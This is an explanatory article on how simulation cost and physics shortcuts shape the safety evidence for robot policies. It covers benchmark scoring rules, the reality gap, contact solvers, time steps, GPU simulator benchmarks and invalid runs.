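# How the cost and limits of simulation decide which robot and agent safety claims are tested

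## What a simulator contributes to a safety claim

A robot simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the things around it move, and what the robot's sensors would register. Engineers use simulators to train and test robot arms, walking robots, drones and automated vehicles before the machines work near people. Developers of software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, similarly train and test them on imitation websites, files and accounts. Much of the evidence that these systems are safe therefore comes from simulated runs, and it covers only the situations the simulator could run.

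Suppose a manufacturer announces that its kitchen robot injured no one in 10,000 simulated runs. A reader cannot tell from this whether the simulated kitchens had any people in them, and quite possibly they did not. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored the safety of 24 robot policies (programs, usually learned, that turn a robot's observations into actions) on two widely used collections of tabletop and kitchen tasks, and no human appears in any of the scenes. Simulated people, where they exist, are typically simplified agents with preset motions and a few basic reactions (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, 2026). The reader also does not know which software computed the contact between the robot's arm and a person's body, or what rule separated an injury from a harmless bump.

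### One simulated run, step by step

People use the word "simulator" loosely for several pieces of software, which Brown, Varadharajan and colleagues, in *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning*, take care to separate. The physics engine computes how bodies move and push on each other. A simulation framework surrounds the engine with robot models, scenes and sensors. A benchmark adds a fixed list of tasks and the rule that decides whether a run succeeded. Together they carry out a loop:

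1. The run begins in some state, meaning the position and velocity of every object and every robot joint.
2. The policy receives an observation of that state and returns an action, such as a target angle for each joint.
3. The physics engine works out the forces from motors, gravity and contact. The routine that handles touching bodies is the contact solver.
4. The engine converts the forces into accelerations and moves everything forward by one time step, a small fixed slice of simulated time.
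5. The framework calculates what the cameras and other sensors would register in the new state, and the loop starts again.
6. A rule reads the simulated state, during the run or at its end, and returns a verdict.

In MuJoCo, a physics engine many robotics groups use, a single function call handles the middle of this loop. It computes accelerations from the current state and control, then advances the state by one time step. The policy usually acts less often than once per time step. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 97 risky manipulation tasks, ran the physics 120 times per simulated second and the policy 15 times, so the engine took eight time steps for each action. A 90-second run at that rate contains 10,800 time steps, and an error in any of them carries over into the next.

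The choice of simulator and its settings can greatly affect results, so a description of a test is incomplete if it says only that the test was done "in simulation." *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes HARBOR, a system in which AI agents set up robot training in several simulators. On real robots, policies trained in one simulator succeeded in at most two of ten trials per task, while policies from three others succeeded in four to nine. HARBOR's developers attributed the gap mainly to their system's difficulty in finding physics settings that gave stable control in the weakest simulator, so the results don't cleanly rank the simulators themselves.

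### From a pile of runs to a failure rate

A scenario is one specified situation in which the system runs and a rule judges it: this kitchen, this instruction, a cup at this spot, a floor this slippery. A regime is broader, a range of conditions such as wet floors or contact with a person, and it contains many scenarios. A failure rate is the probability that the system fails in a run drawn from a stated set of scenarios. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write it as

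$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right]$$

Here **x** is a sequence of disturbances to the system during the run, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The function *f* turns those disturbances into the resulting history of states, and ψ is the safety property, for instance that the vehicle never hits a pedestrian. The term in braces is 1 when the history breaks the property and 0 otherwise. The expectation averages these values, weighting each sequence of disturbances by its probability.

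Those weights come from a probability model, which Corso and colleagues say testers build from expert knowledge or learn from data. The formula doesn't check that model against the place where the robot will work. The property ψ also covers the robot and its surroundings together, so a robot's failure rate is defined only for a particular set of situations.

The number of injuries in a simulated test depends heavily on which conditions the test set includes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the kitchen robot never injures anyone on a dry floor but injures someone in 2% of runs on a wet one. Then 10,000 runs would produce no injuries if no floors are wet, about ten if one floor in twenty is wet, and about two hundred if every floor is wet.

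The overall rate of safety violations in SafeStage depends on which hazards the benchmark includes. In 27 of its tasks, a hazard is present from the start, such as a bottle standing on the can that the robot must move. In 40 tasks, the hazard is along the path of the movement, and in 30 it is in what the robot leaves behind, such as an object too near the edge of a shelf. Across four policies under ordinary instructions, the violation rate was about 92% for the first group, 68% for the second and 52% for the third, or 70% overall. Without the 27 tasks in the first group, the overall rate would have been about 61% for the same policies.

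A robot can also have a low failure rate because it does very little. Of the four policies, one called GR00T had the lowest violation rate on hazards left behind, 39%, but it completed only 11% of all its tasks. Luo and colleagues suspect that it seldom got as far as placing the object.

### The rule that judges the run

Someone has to turn "injury" or "success" into a condition that a computer can test. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes the usual method, which is to compute a score for the whole run and declare a failure when the score crosses a threshold. Fan and colleagues, for example, set a limit of 200 newtons on contact force, which they took from a technical specification on contact between humans and robots. They present the limit as a stand-in and don't claim that forces just below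 it are safe in someone's home.

Rules of this kind can misjudge runs. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, looked for mistakes in the success rules of three manipulation benchmarks. They had a language model read each task's instruction and the code of its rule, propose situations where the two would disagree, and build those situations in the simulator. A separate model, which did not see the code, then judged from rendered images whether the robot had done the task. The search found 61 distinct defects in 142 tasks, and two human annotators confirmed all of them. Forty were phantom successes, where the rule passes a run that does not satisfy the instruction, and 21 were silent failures, where the rule fails a run that does.

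In one task, the robot had to place a computer mouse on a stand. The rule checked whether the mouse was within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and whether the gripper had received the command to open. It returned success while the gripper still held the mouse 21 cm above the stand. In another task, a robot put a stapler on its mat and let go, but the rule returned failure because the stapler was 5° off a required angle that was not in the instruction.

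Song and colleagues then repaired the rules and rescored the same runs by published policies. For the worst-affected policy, 9.1% of verdicts changed. The policies kept their rankings, but scores on single tasks sometimes changed greatly. On ringing a bell, one policy fell from 95% to 20% because its gripper tended to stop above the bell without touching it. Repairs lowered the scores on one benchmark and raised them on another, so a reader cannot simply mark all simulated scores down. Faults elsewhere in a benchmark, such as in its starting positions, can distort scores more. Li and colleagues report an audit whose corrections raised one method's score on a set of tasks from 0.4% to 53.2% and moved it from last place to first.

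These rules judge whether the robot did its job. Task success is not evidence that the robot is safe, so a manufacturer making a safety claim needs a separate rule. SafeStage gives each run two marks, *S* for reaching the goal and *V* for violating the safety condition, and counts a safe success only when *S* = 1 and *V* = 0. Under ordinary instructions, the four policies reached the goal in 33.7% of runs and did so safely in 9.8%, so about 71% of the successful runs were unsafe. Fan and colleagues, using different tasks and conditions, found that between 38% and 56% of successful kitchen runs broke at least one safety condition, depending on the policy.

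The safety rules can be wrong too, though the SafeStage rules mostly agreed with human reviewers in a check of 240 videos. The rules missed about one in eighty of the violations the reviewers saw, and about one in twenty-four of the violations the rules flagged looked safe to the reviewers. The check is weakest for brief contacts and small clearances, which people also find hard to see on video.

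### The reality gap and the performance gap

Even a correct verdict concerns a simulated kitchen. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two ways in which simulation and reality can come apart. The reality gap is the difference between the environments themselves. It has a part for dynamics, meaning how things move, and a part for perception, meaning what the sensors register:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\left[D\left(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\right)\right]$$

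$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\left[D\left(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]$$

For a state *s* and an action *a* from the real world, *T* gives the probabilities of what happens next, in the simulator and in reality, and *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The dynamics gap is the average of this distance over real states and actions. The perception formula does the same for *O*, the sensor readings that a given state produces.

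The performance gap belongs to one particular policy π:

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left|J_{\mathcal{M}_s}(\pi) - J_{\mathcal{M}_r}(\pi)\right|$$

*J* is the average total reward that the policy collects, in the simulated environment and in the real one. If a run scores 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the gap is the difference between two success rates. Li and colleagues mention ReSkill, whose programs succeeded in 72 of 80 trials in rebuilt simulated scenes and in 62 of 80 on the real robot, a performance gap of 12.5 percentage points. If a run scores −1 for an injury and 0 otherwise, the gap is the difference between two injury rates. Because the gap is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether the simulation was too optimistic or too pessimistic, which a safety reviewer would very much want to know. The gap can also be zero for a policy that fails every time in both environments.

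A policy developed in an inaccurate simulator can still work well on a real robot. Even large errors in simulated colours and lighting hardly matter to a walking robot that relies on sensors in its joints. Developers can also make a policy tolerant of errors by having the robot move slowly, or by training it across thousands of randomly varied frictions, masses and delays so that the real world is one more variation. Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable nor necessary. Drones with control policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions at racing, even though no simulator reproduces turbulent air exactly.

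The reverse case is more worrying for safety. The reality gap is an average, so a simulator can be accurate in almost every situation and badly wrong in one, and a policy may spend its time in that one. Training makes this more likely because it reinforces whatever scores well, including behaviour that works only because of an error in the simulated physics. A small error can also lower a policy's score. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) traces failures on tasks with thin-walled containers to a fixed threshold in a physics engine's collision detection that produced contacts where nothing touched. With a smaller threshold, one policy's successes on those tasks rose from 89 to 98 out of 100, while its success rate on 39 other tasks did not change. These results come from simulation, so they do not measure the reality gap, but they show how an error can go unnoticed until a task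 depends on it.

The dynamics gap is an average over real states and actions, so a developer who has never recorded the kitchen robot's arm pressing against a person cannot calculate the gap for that situation or know whether it is small.

### Why testers simulate anyway, and who chooses the scenarios

Testers accept the limits of simulation because real trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Brown and colleagues say simulation is orders of magnitude faster, safer and cheaper. Real trials need hardware and usually a person to reset the scene, and no two are quite alike, whereas a simulator can in principle repeat a situation exactly. One automated test station that Li and colleagues describe completed about 850 real robot runs in 24 hours with three human interventions. At that rate, 10,000 runs would take nearly twelve days, and that is for tasks a machine can reset by itself.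 Another group stopped its real-robot tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware. Some robots could also injure people, and few people would want the first thousand trials of a robot that might crush a hand to put anyone's hands at risk. Corso and colleagues add that a system near release may fail so rarely that ordinary testing is unlikely to catch a failure.

So most runs will be simulated, and some of the selection among them is deliberate. SafeStage keeps a task only if the robot has at least one safe way to complete it, which is sensible but excludes every situation where the right response is to refuse. Other selection happens almost by accident. RoboTwin 2.0, one of the benchmarks in the study by Song and colleagues, keeps a random starting arrangement only if a scripted demonstration program passes the success rule on it, so the policy is never tested on arrangements where the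 script fails. Researchers may also pick a simulator for its speed or convenience, as Brown and colleagues observe, and then test whatever that simulator handles well.

An untested regime is a set of conditions that the system may meet in use but for which no valid test result exists. Wet floors, for example, might be untested because an engineer judged them unimportant, the contact calculations took too long, or the simulation broke down when the robot slipped. Or perhaps no one had measured how the robot's feet grip wet tile, or no one had time to build the scene. A faster computer would help with only some of these problems. Judging a safety claim that rests on simulation therefore requires knowing who or what determined which scenarios were run.

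## Why accurate contact is expensive and what fast simulators give up

Injuries, dropped glasses and slips on wet floors all involve contact between bodies, which is the hardest thing for a physics engine to compute. Motion without contact takes little computing time. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023), which surveys and tests the methods that engines use, puts it at a few microseconds per step for a humanoid robot with 36 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). When the robot's foot lands or its fingers close on a cup, the engine must take shorter time steps and solve a much harder problem at each one. Developers can speed up the simulation by simplifying the problem or lengthening the step, but this introduces errors in the contact itself.

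### Stiff contact and short time steps

Solid objects that touch deform very slightly, and the deformation pushes them apart. A common model treats the contact as a spring, where the force equals the stiffness times the depth of overlap between the simulated shapes. *CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025) gives steel a stiffness of around 10⁷ newtons per metre. A 100-gram spoon resting on something that stiff sinks in about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre.

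If the spoon falls 20 cm, it lands at about 2 metres per second, and the collision lasts about 0.3 ms by a textbook estimate. With a time step of 1 ms, the simulated spoon can be 2 mm inside the surface before the engine detects any overlap. The spring formula then gives a force of 20,000 newtons, about the weight of a two-tonne car, and the spoon shoots off. A simple engine that updates the motion using the force at the start of each step would need steps below about 0.2 ms to stay stable, or more than 5,000 per simulated second. Numerical analysts call equations like these stiff because they combine very fast and slow motion.

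Most robotics engines avoid this limit by solving for the forces and the end-of-step velocities together. This keeps the simulation stable at much longer steps, but the engine still computes nothing between steps. In 10 ms the spoon moves 2 cm, so it can be above a thin wire at one step and below it at the next without the engine detecting contact. In milder cases the shapes overlap, the correction pushes them too far apart, they meet again, and the object rattles.

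Small objects need even shorter time steps. Ta, Dinkel and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Time Step Frequency on the Realism of Robotic Manipulation*, had a simulated arm pick up an electronic component with the volume of a 5.6 mm cube. In Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, the pick was accurate at 165 and 180 steps per simulated second, but not at 145 or below. With a half-size robot, only 180 was enough. A run took 10.5 seconds to compute at 120 steps per second and 18.5 seconds at 180. They measured error against their own simulation at 360 steps per second, so they tested whether shorter steps would change the result, not whether the result matched a real robot. SafeStage's 120 steps per second may well be enough for bottles and cans, but a tester couldn't assume the same for a pill or a screw.

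### What the contact solver has to work out

Many engines omit the spring and treat bodies as perfectly rigid. Their contact solvers look for forces that obey three laws at every contact point. In the notation of Le Lidec and colleagues, λ_N is the force pushing the surfaces apart, λ_T is the friction force along them, c_N is the speed at which they separate, c_T is the velocity at which they slide, and μ is the coefficient of friction.

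- Bodies push but never pull, do not move further into each other, and exert no force once they are separating: $0 \le \lambda_N \perp c_N \ge 0$. The symbol ⊥ means that at least one of the two quantities is zero.
- Friction has a limit proportional to how hard the surfaces press together: $\|\lambda_T\| \le \mu\lambda_N$.
- When the surfaces slide, friction is at that limit and opposes the sliding: $\lambda_T = -\mu\lambda_N\, c_T/\|c_T\|$.

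Accurate contact is hard to compute because each contact can stick, slide or separate. The outcome depends on the velocities after the step, which depend on the forces the solver is still computing. The contacts also affect each other, since pressing on one mug in a pile shifts the load on the others. Kurtz and Castro dropped 20 balls and cubes into a simulated bin and counted up to 77 contacts at once. With three possibilities for each contact, that makes more than 10³⁶ combinations. They note that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

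The contact laws sometimes have more than one solution. When a four-legged robot stands still, many different sets of friction forces at its feet would keep it in place. Some solvers return a set in which the feet strain against each other, and Le Lidec and colleagues warn that such forces may not match what force sensors would measure. The robot's motion is still correct, so nobody watching the simulation would notice. But a safety rule based on forces, such as the 200-newton limit that Fan and colleagues used, could give the wrong result.

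### The shortcuts and their errors

Real surfaces meet over a patch, but many engines reduce the patch to one or a few points. This saves a lot of geometric computation but loses how pressure spreads across the surface. A single point also doesn't resist twisting, so a cup held between two simulated fingertips may pivot where a real one would stay put. Drake, an engine from the Toyota Research Institute, can compute the pressure over the whole patch. In Kurtz and Castro's tests, geometry calculations often took a large part of the computing time in the scenes that used this method.

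Simulators can also reduce computation by simplifying friction. The limit on friction is the same in every direction, so the allowed forces form a round cone. Some engines replace the cone with a four-sided pyramid, because older and well-studied methods can solve the resulting linear problem. In the pyramid that Le Lidec and colleagues describe, each of the two sideways components may reach the limit separately, so friction along the diagonals can be 41% too strong. When they set a cube sliding straight ahead under this rule, it drifted to one side. A pyramid with more sides reduces the drift but requires more computation. According to its feature list, MuJoCo lets users choose between pyramids and smooth cones.

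Sliding objects that hover come from a different change. Several engines, including MuJoCo and Drake, relax the first of the three laws so that the problem becomes convex, meaning that a solver can move steadily towards a single best answer without getting stuck. A body that slides then feels the surface before it touches it, at a height of

$$h = \Delta t\,\mu\,\|c_T\|$$

where Δt is the time step. A plate sliding at 1 metre per second with a friction coefficient of 0.4 floats 4 mm above the table at a 10 ms step and 0.4 mm above it at 1 ms. Le Lidec and colleagues say that shorter steps can keep this under control, and that roboticists still disagree about whether it matters. Kurtz and Castro are less relaxed about it. In engines with soft contacts, they write, part of the gap depends on a damping setting and remains however short the step is, so users end up choosing less realistic settings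 to hide it.

MuJoCo also softens every contact a little, which makes the answer unique and easier to compute. Its developers list soft contacts as a feature. Le Lidec and colleagues object that MuJoCo derives the amount of softness from the solver's equations rather than from the material, and they find no physical justification for it. When they simulated a standing four-legged robot being pushed sideways, softened friction made the contact points oscillate along the floor instead of staying still.

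A developer can also limit how long the solver works. One popular method cycles through the contacts, adjusting the force at one contact at a time, until the changes are small or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. It works poorly when a heavy body presses on a light one. With a 1,000 kg cube on top of a 1-gram cube, solvers of this type reached the maximum and produced unrealistic motion, while methods that solve for all the contacts together handled the case. That example is deliberately extreme, but in kitchen tasks a heavy robot arm often presses on a light object.

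Many engines also use a single coefficient of friction, although it takes more force to start an object sliding than to keep it sliding. Kurtz and Castro demonstrated the difference with a 1 kg box on a shaking conveyor belt, where friction halves once the box starts to slide, a sudden drop that an engine with one coefficient cannot reproduce.

How much the choice of contact model matters depends on the scene. Le Lidec and colleagues ran one walking controller for a small four-legged robot with several contact models. On flat ground with good grip (a friction coefficient of 0.9), the robot's speed was nearly the same with all of them. On bumpy ground with a coefficient of 0.3, the speeds soon diverged. A developer who compared engines on a dry, level floor would find that they agree, and might then trust any of them on a wet one. The experiment didn't include a real robot, so it shows that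 the models disagree but not which was right. The researchers also rebuilt the contact solvers in their own software, which isolates the solver's effect but leaves out refinements in the original engines. Their most complete model also broke the laws of contact at times, because its solver reached its iteration limit on the difficult ground. They concluded that every existing approach compromises on accuracy, robustness or efficiency.

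### Letting the time step change during a run

Car and aircraft engineers have long used simulation software that shortens the time step when things happen fast and lengthens it when little is happening. This approach mostly failed in robotics because stiff contact forced the steps to be tiny. Older variable-step methods also often fail on a long step, discard the work and try again with a shorter one. Kurtz and Castro's CENIC method makes the approach practical by turning each step into a convex problem that the solver can finish whatever the step's length.

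CENIC computes each step twice, once as a single step of length δt and once as two steps of half that length. If the single step leads to positions $\hat{\mathbf{q}}$ and the two half-steps lead to positions $\mathbf{q}$, the difference between them gives an estimate of the error:

$$e = \|\mathbf{S}(\mathbf{q}-\hat{\mathbf{q}})\|_\infty \approx c\,\delta t^{\,p}$$

The matrix **S** puts distances and angles on a common scale, and the norm picks out the largest difference. The constant *c* is unknown, but *p* is 2 for this method. A step that just met the user's tolerance ε would satisfy $\varepsilon = c\,\delta t_{\text{new}}^{\,p}$, and dividing one relation by the other removes *c*:

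$$\delta t_{\text{new}} = \delta t\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{e}\right)^{1/p}$$

Suppose a 10 ms step has an error of 0.004 and the tolerance is 0.001. The ratio of tolerance to error is a quarter, and its square root is a half, so the formula gives a 5 ms step. CENIC rejects the failed step, shortens the new one by another 10% as a safety margin, and tries again at 4.5 ms. When the error is well below the tolerance, the next step can be up to five times longer.

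Kurtz and Castro tried the method on a task with thin and hard objects. A person remotely controlled a real two-armed robot to drop a spatula, a spoon and a mug into a thin-walled bin, then tip the bin out over a wire dish rack. The researchers replayed the recorded arm movements in simulation, both with fixed time steps and with CENIC's variable ones. The speeds below are real-time rates, so at 200%, a minute of the task took half a minute to compute.

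| Time step | Real-time rate | Visible errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 20 ms | 102% | Yes |
| Fixed, 10 ms | 180% | Yes |
| Fixed, 2 ms | 43% | Yes |
| Fixed, 1 ms | 21% | No |
| Variable, tolerance 0.1 | 218% | Yes |
| Variable, tolerance 0.01 | 463% | Yes |
| Variable, tolerance 0.001 | 342% | No |
| Variable, tolerance 0.0001 | 132% | No |

With fixed steps, the objects stopped rattling and passing through the rack only at 1 ms, and at that step size a minute of the task took nearly five minutes to compute. CENIC avoided both problems in under 18 seconds, slowing down while the utensils were hitting the rack and speeding up as they settled. The fixed-step run was faster at 10 ms than at 20 ms, despite having twice as many steps. Kurtz and Castro don't explain this, but deep overlaps between objects at the longer step may have made each contact problem harder to solve.

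A team short of computing time would be tempted to use the fixed 10 ms step because it runs more than eight times as fast as a 1 ms step. Simulation errors could then go unnoticed, since nobody watches every video in a batch of 10,000 runs.

The evidence comes from one task and one recording, and Kurtz and Castro looked for errors by eye. They used their own software for the fixed-step runs as well, so the table doesn't rank MuJoCo or Isaac Sim. The simulated utensils did not follow quite the same paths as the real ones, as expected for tumbling objects. CENIC does not guarantee that thin objects never pass through each other, and its developers suggest a tolerance slightly smaller than the smallest feature in the scene. The tolerance limits only numerical error, not error from wrong friction or mass values that the user enters.

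The error tolerance applies only to positions, which is a further limit for safety rules that depend on forces. Kurtz and Castro left velocities out of the error estimate because velocities jump at every impact and would require very short steps. Leaving them out made contact-heavy simulations more than ten times faster, but positions can look right while the forces are wrong. In another of their tests, a gripper held a peg wedged between its fingers. An older variable-step method produced believable positions but noisy contact forces, and the gripper later dropped the peg when it should have held on. CENIC's contact forces in the same test were smooth.

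Kurtz and Castro also compared speeds across engines by dropping a model of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, with its motors off. At a 1 ms step, MuJoCo let the robot sink up to 3.1 cm into the ground. CENIC, running with a fixed step for this comparison, let it sink 6.4 mm and needed about a fifth more solver iterations. The researchers caution against concluding that MuJoCo is five times less accurate, because they designed the test to measure speed, not quality, and left every engine on its default settings. Those settings differ in how soft they make the contacts, and a user can change them. All the engines produced motion that looked plausible, so an engineer who checks a simulation by watching it could miss that a robot has sunk 3 cm into the floor.

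### Thousands of scenes at once

CENIC's published results come from a single processor thread. Large-scale robot training instead uses graphics processors (GPUs), which perform thousands of similar calculations at once and so can advance thousands of copies of a scene together. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven GPU simulators on one workstation, comparing their speed, their agreement with a real experiment, and whether the same run gives the same result twice.

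They measured speed in two scenes, with a 10 ms time step and no image rendering. One was a robot arm that moved towards random joint positions. The other was a stack of 27 cubes that fell to the ground, which creates many contacts. They increased the number of copies until the simulator could take no more, and then calculated

$$\text{FPS} = \frac{N_{\text{env}} \times N_{\text{step}}}{T_{\text{step}}}$$

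where $N_{\text{env}}$ is the number of copies, $N_{\text{step}}$ is the number of time steps in each, and $T_{\text{step}}$ is the computing time. A "frame" is therefore one time step of one copy.

To compare the simulators with reality, the researchers rolled a steel ball down a wooden slope into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 cm wide. They measured the sizes, masses and friction of the real objects and entered them into each simulator. They recorded the cubes' positions after five seconds in 16 real trials and 16 simulated copies. They then paired each simulated cube with a real one so that the average distance between pairs was as small as possible, and reported that average. The last two columns of the table show the same measure between copies within a run and between repeated runs.

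| Simulator | Arm (frames per second) | Falling cubes (frames per second) | Distance from real experiment (cm) | Difference between copies (cm) | Difference between runs (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 11,124,000 | 22,340 | 4.78 | 0 | 0 |
| MJX | 1,905,000 | 5,340 | 3.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Isaac Lab | 1,851,000 | 471,890 | 5.40 | 4.21 | 0 |
| ManiSkill | 149,000 | 73,750 | 2.52 | 4.76 | 0 |
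| MuJoCo Warp | 3,541,000 | 166,000 | 4.23 | 4.55 | 2.15 |
| Madrona | not supported | 481,080 | 211.60 | 32.53 | 11.47 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 135,000 | 30 | 3.38 | 0 | 1.39 |

Genesis was the fastest simulator with the arm but the fifth fastest with the cubes, where it ran about 500 times slower. Isaac Lab ran four times slower. The scenes differ in more than contact, since 27 loose cubes can move in far more ways than one arm, but speed measured on an arm in empty space is a poor guide to speed in a crowded kitchen. These speeds are also totals across many copies run in parallel, so each copy runs more slowly than the total suggests. Genesis advanced 2,048 copies of the falling cubes together, and each copy ran at about 11% of real time.

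In the rolling-ball experiment, six of the seven simulators put the cubes between 2.5 and 5.4 cm from their real positions, or roughly one to three cube widths. Madrona missed by more than two metres because its cubes met too little friction and kept sliding. It was also the fastest simulator with the falling cubes. Isaac Lab and ManiSkill use the same physics engine, PhysX, but one had twice the other's error, so naming the engine isn't enough to describe a test. The ranking of the closer six is uncertain because Zhang and colleagues don't report how much results would vary between sets of 16 real trials, and part of a 2.5 cm difference could be chance.

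All the copies started from identical conditions with random variation switched off, so in principle they should have ended identically. The results fell into four patterns:

- In Genesis and MJX, copies matched each other and repeated runs matched too.
- In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, copies within a run drifted apart, but a repeated run reproduced the same overall spread.
- In MuJoCo Playground, copies matched within a run, but the next run came out differently.
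- In MuJoCo Warp and Madrona, both copies and runs differed.

Zhang and colleagues trace the differences to rounding. In the single-precision arithmetic common on GPUs, adding 1 to 100,000,000 returns 100,000,000, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the terms, and a GPU may add them in a different order each time. The discrepancy is tiny at first, but it can change which way a cube tips when it lands on its edge, and further collisions enlarge the difference. Repeatability is useful for finding faults (see the section on runs that break down or cannot be repeated), but it doesn't make a simulator accurate. Genesis gave the same answer every time but was off by nearly 5 cm.

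Zhang and colleagues used one graphics card and three scenes, with no cloth, liquids or cameras. They warn that other hardware or software versions could change the figures.

### The claim of 43 million frames a second

When Genesis was released in late 2024, its developers announced speeds of up to 43 million frames per second for simple simulations, or 430,000 times real time, according to The Decoder's *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality*. The two figures agree if each frame is a 10 ms time step. The project's documentation page *Why A New Physics Simulator* also says that Genesis is 10 to 80 times faster than other GPU simulators "without any compromise on simulation accuracy and fidelity".

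Stone Tao, a developer of the rival simulator ManiSkill, disputed the claim in a blog post. When pipe2devnull complained on Hacker News that the figure came from an arm that wasn't moving, Tao replied that the developers had probably run fair tests, with the same scene in each simulator. Tao's objection was that the scene showed nothing useful.

The Genesis developers responded with many further tests and published the scripts. They confirmed that the release figure came from a robot arm in a "static setting". The new tests added random movement, continuous collisions, and grasping balls, cubes and jointed objects, and one part directly addressed the charge that Genesis was 150 times slower than they had claimed. The two sides therefore agree on what the release figure measured but disagree about whether it matters.

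In GPUSimBench, an independent benchmark, Genesis simulated a moving arm about 3 times as fast as MuJoCo Warp, 6 times as fast as Isaac Lab and MJX, and 75 times as fast as ManiSkill. Genesis is therefore very fast for a lone arm, but the claimed 10-to-80-fold advantage holds against only some of its rivals. With falling cubes, it was about 21 times slower than Isaac Lab. Its results also differed more from the real experiment than those of four other simulators, which is hard to reconcile with the claim "without any compromise". Zhang and colleagues tested Genesis 0.3.11, and later versions may do better.

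Like Genesis, ManiSkill advertises its speed on an easy scene. Its *Performance Benchmarking* page lists one task, balancing a pole on a cart, which involves no contact. The developers match settings closely when they compare simulators that share the PhysX engine, but they leave open how to compare fairly with engines such as MuJoCo.

### The engines in late 2026

The software has changed since GPUSimBench. Çelebi (2026) reported that Newton, an engine NVIDIA developed with Google DeepMind and Disney Research, left beta in March 2026. Users can choose among several solvers, including MuJoCo Warp. NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* says that most engines trade speed for realism and presents Newton as designed for both. According to Blockchain News, Newton also uses Drake's method of computing pressure over a contact patch,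 which would remove one of the older shortcuts for tasks such as plugging in a connector.

Isaac Lab 3.0 followed in November. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), written for NVIDIA, describes how researchers are moving from teaching robots to walk to teaching them to align gears, connect cables and assemble small components. Short time steps and accurate contact matter most for small, stiff, tight-fitting objects like these. Zhang and colleagues tested Isaac Lab 2.2.1 with PhysX, so their results don't describe version 3.0 running on Newton.

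Upgrading an engine can also change what an old test measures. NVIDIA's *Release notes* for Isaac Sim 6.2.0 list new versions of Newton, MuJoCo and MuJoCo Warp, along with a tool for converting PhysX scenes to Newton. Isaac Lab's developers changed the order of the four numbers that encode an object's orientation, to match Newton and PhysX. A test scene that still uses the old order could place a cup on its side without an error message, and the robot would then face a different scenario from the one in the test report.

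## What happens to runs that break down or cannot be repeated

Some simulated runs don't produce a usable result. In an invalid run, the simulated physics breaks down, and nothing after that point shows how the robot would have behaved. In other runs the physics looks normal, but the same test passes one time and fails the next. Testers have to decide how to count both kinds of run, and their decision can affect the failure rate more than the recorded failures do.

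### How the physics breaks down

Suppose two simulated fingertips hold the same 100-gram spoon from both sides, with a total contact stiffness of 10⁷ newtons per metre. A simple engine works out the force at the start of each 1 ms step and applies it for the whole step. If the spoon sits a thousandth of a millimetre off centre, the fingertips push it back with 10 newtons. A real push would weaken as the spoon neared the centre, but the simulated push stays constant during the step and moves the spoon to a tenth of a millimetre off centre on the other side. The force is now about a hundred times as large. The next step throws the spoon back to about 1 cm off centre, and the one after that leaves it 95 cm away, moving at 960 metres per second.

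In three steps, a spoon at rest gains as much energy as a one-tonne car has at 35 km/h. Real fingertips holding a spoon cannot create energy, so a jump like this is a sign that the simulated physics has failed. Each further step multiplies the distance by about 98. After roughly two dozen steps, the numbers exceed the largest value single-precision arithmetic can hold, and the computer records infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN ("not a number"). Arithmetic with NaN gives NaN again, so the error spreads to whatever the spoon touches.

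Most robotics engines avoid this runaway, but they can still break down. Simulately's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a community guide to robot simulators, lists large joint forces, a long time step, and hard collisions between parts of a model as common causes of instability in MuJoCo. It suggests shortening the step from 5 ms to 2 ms, or to 0.01 ms when debugging. A run at 0.01 ms needs 500 times as many steps as one at 5 ms, so few teams could use that setting for a whole batch of tests.

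Deep penetration, where simulated bodies overlap, is another sign that a simulation is failing, and it gets worse the faster the bodies collide. A robot that falls, hits a person or crushes a glass produces high speeds, large forces and many new contacts within a few steps. Safety tests exist to examine these events, which are also the most likely to break the simulation, so the invalid runs in a batch are unlikely to be a random sample.

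The physics can also fail while every number stays finite, and a check for NaN would miss such a failure. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) found a scenario in which a software bug let a simulated car drive through a street barrier in all ten repeats. The simulator reported between zero and five collisions per run, although the drives looked the same.

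### What the software does next

According to its *Simulation* documentation page, MuJoCo checks positions and velocities for invalid or overly large values at every time step, then computes the accelerations and checks those too before it moves anything. If it finds such a value, it resets the simulation automatically. In the case Simulately describes, the user also sees a warning that names the faulty value and the simulated time.

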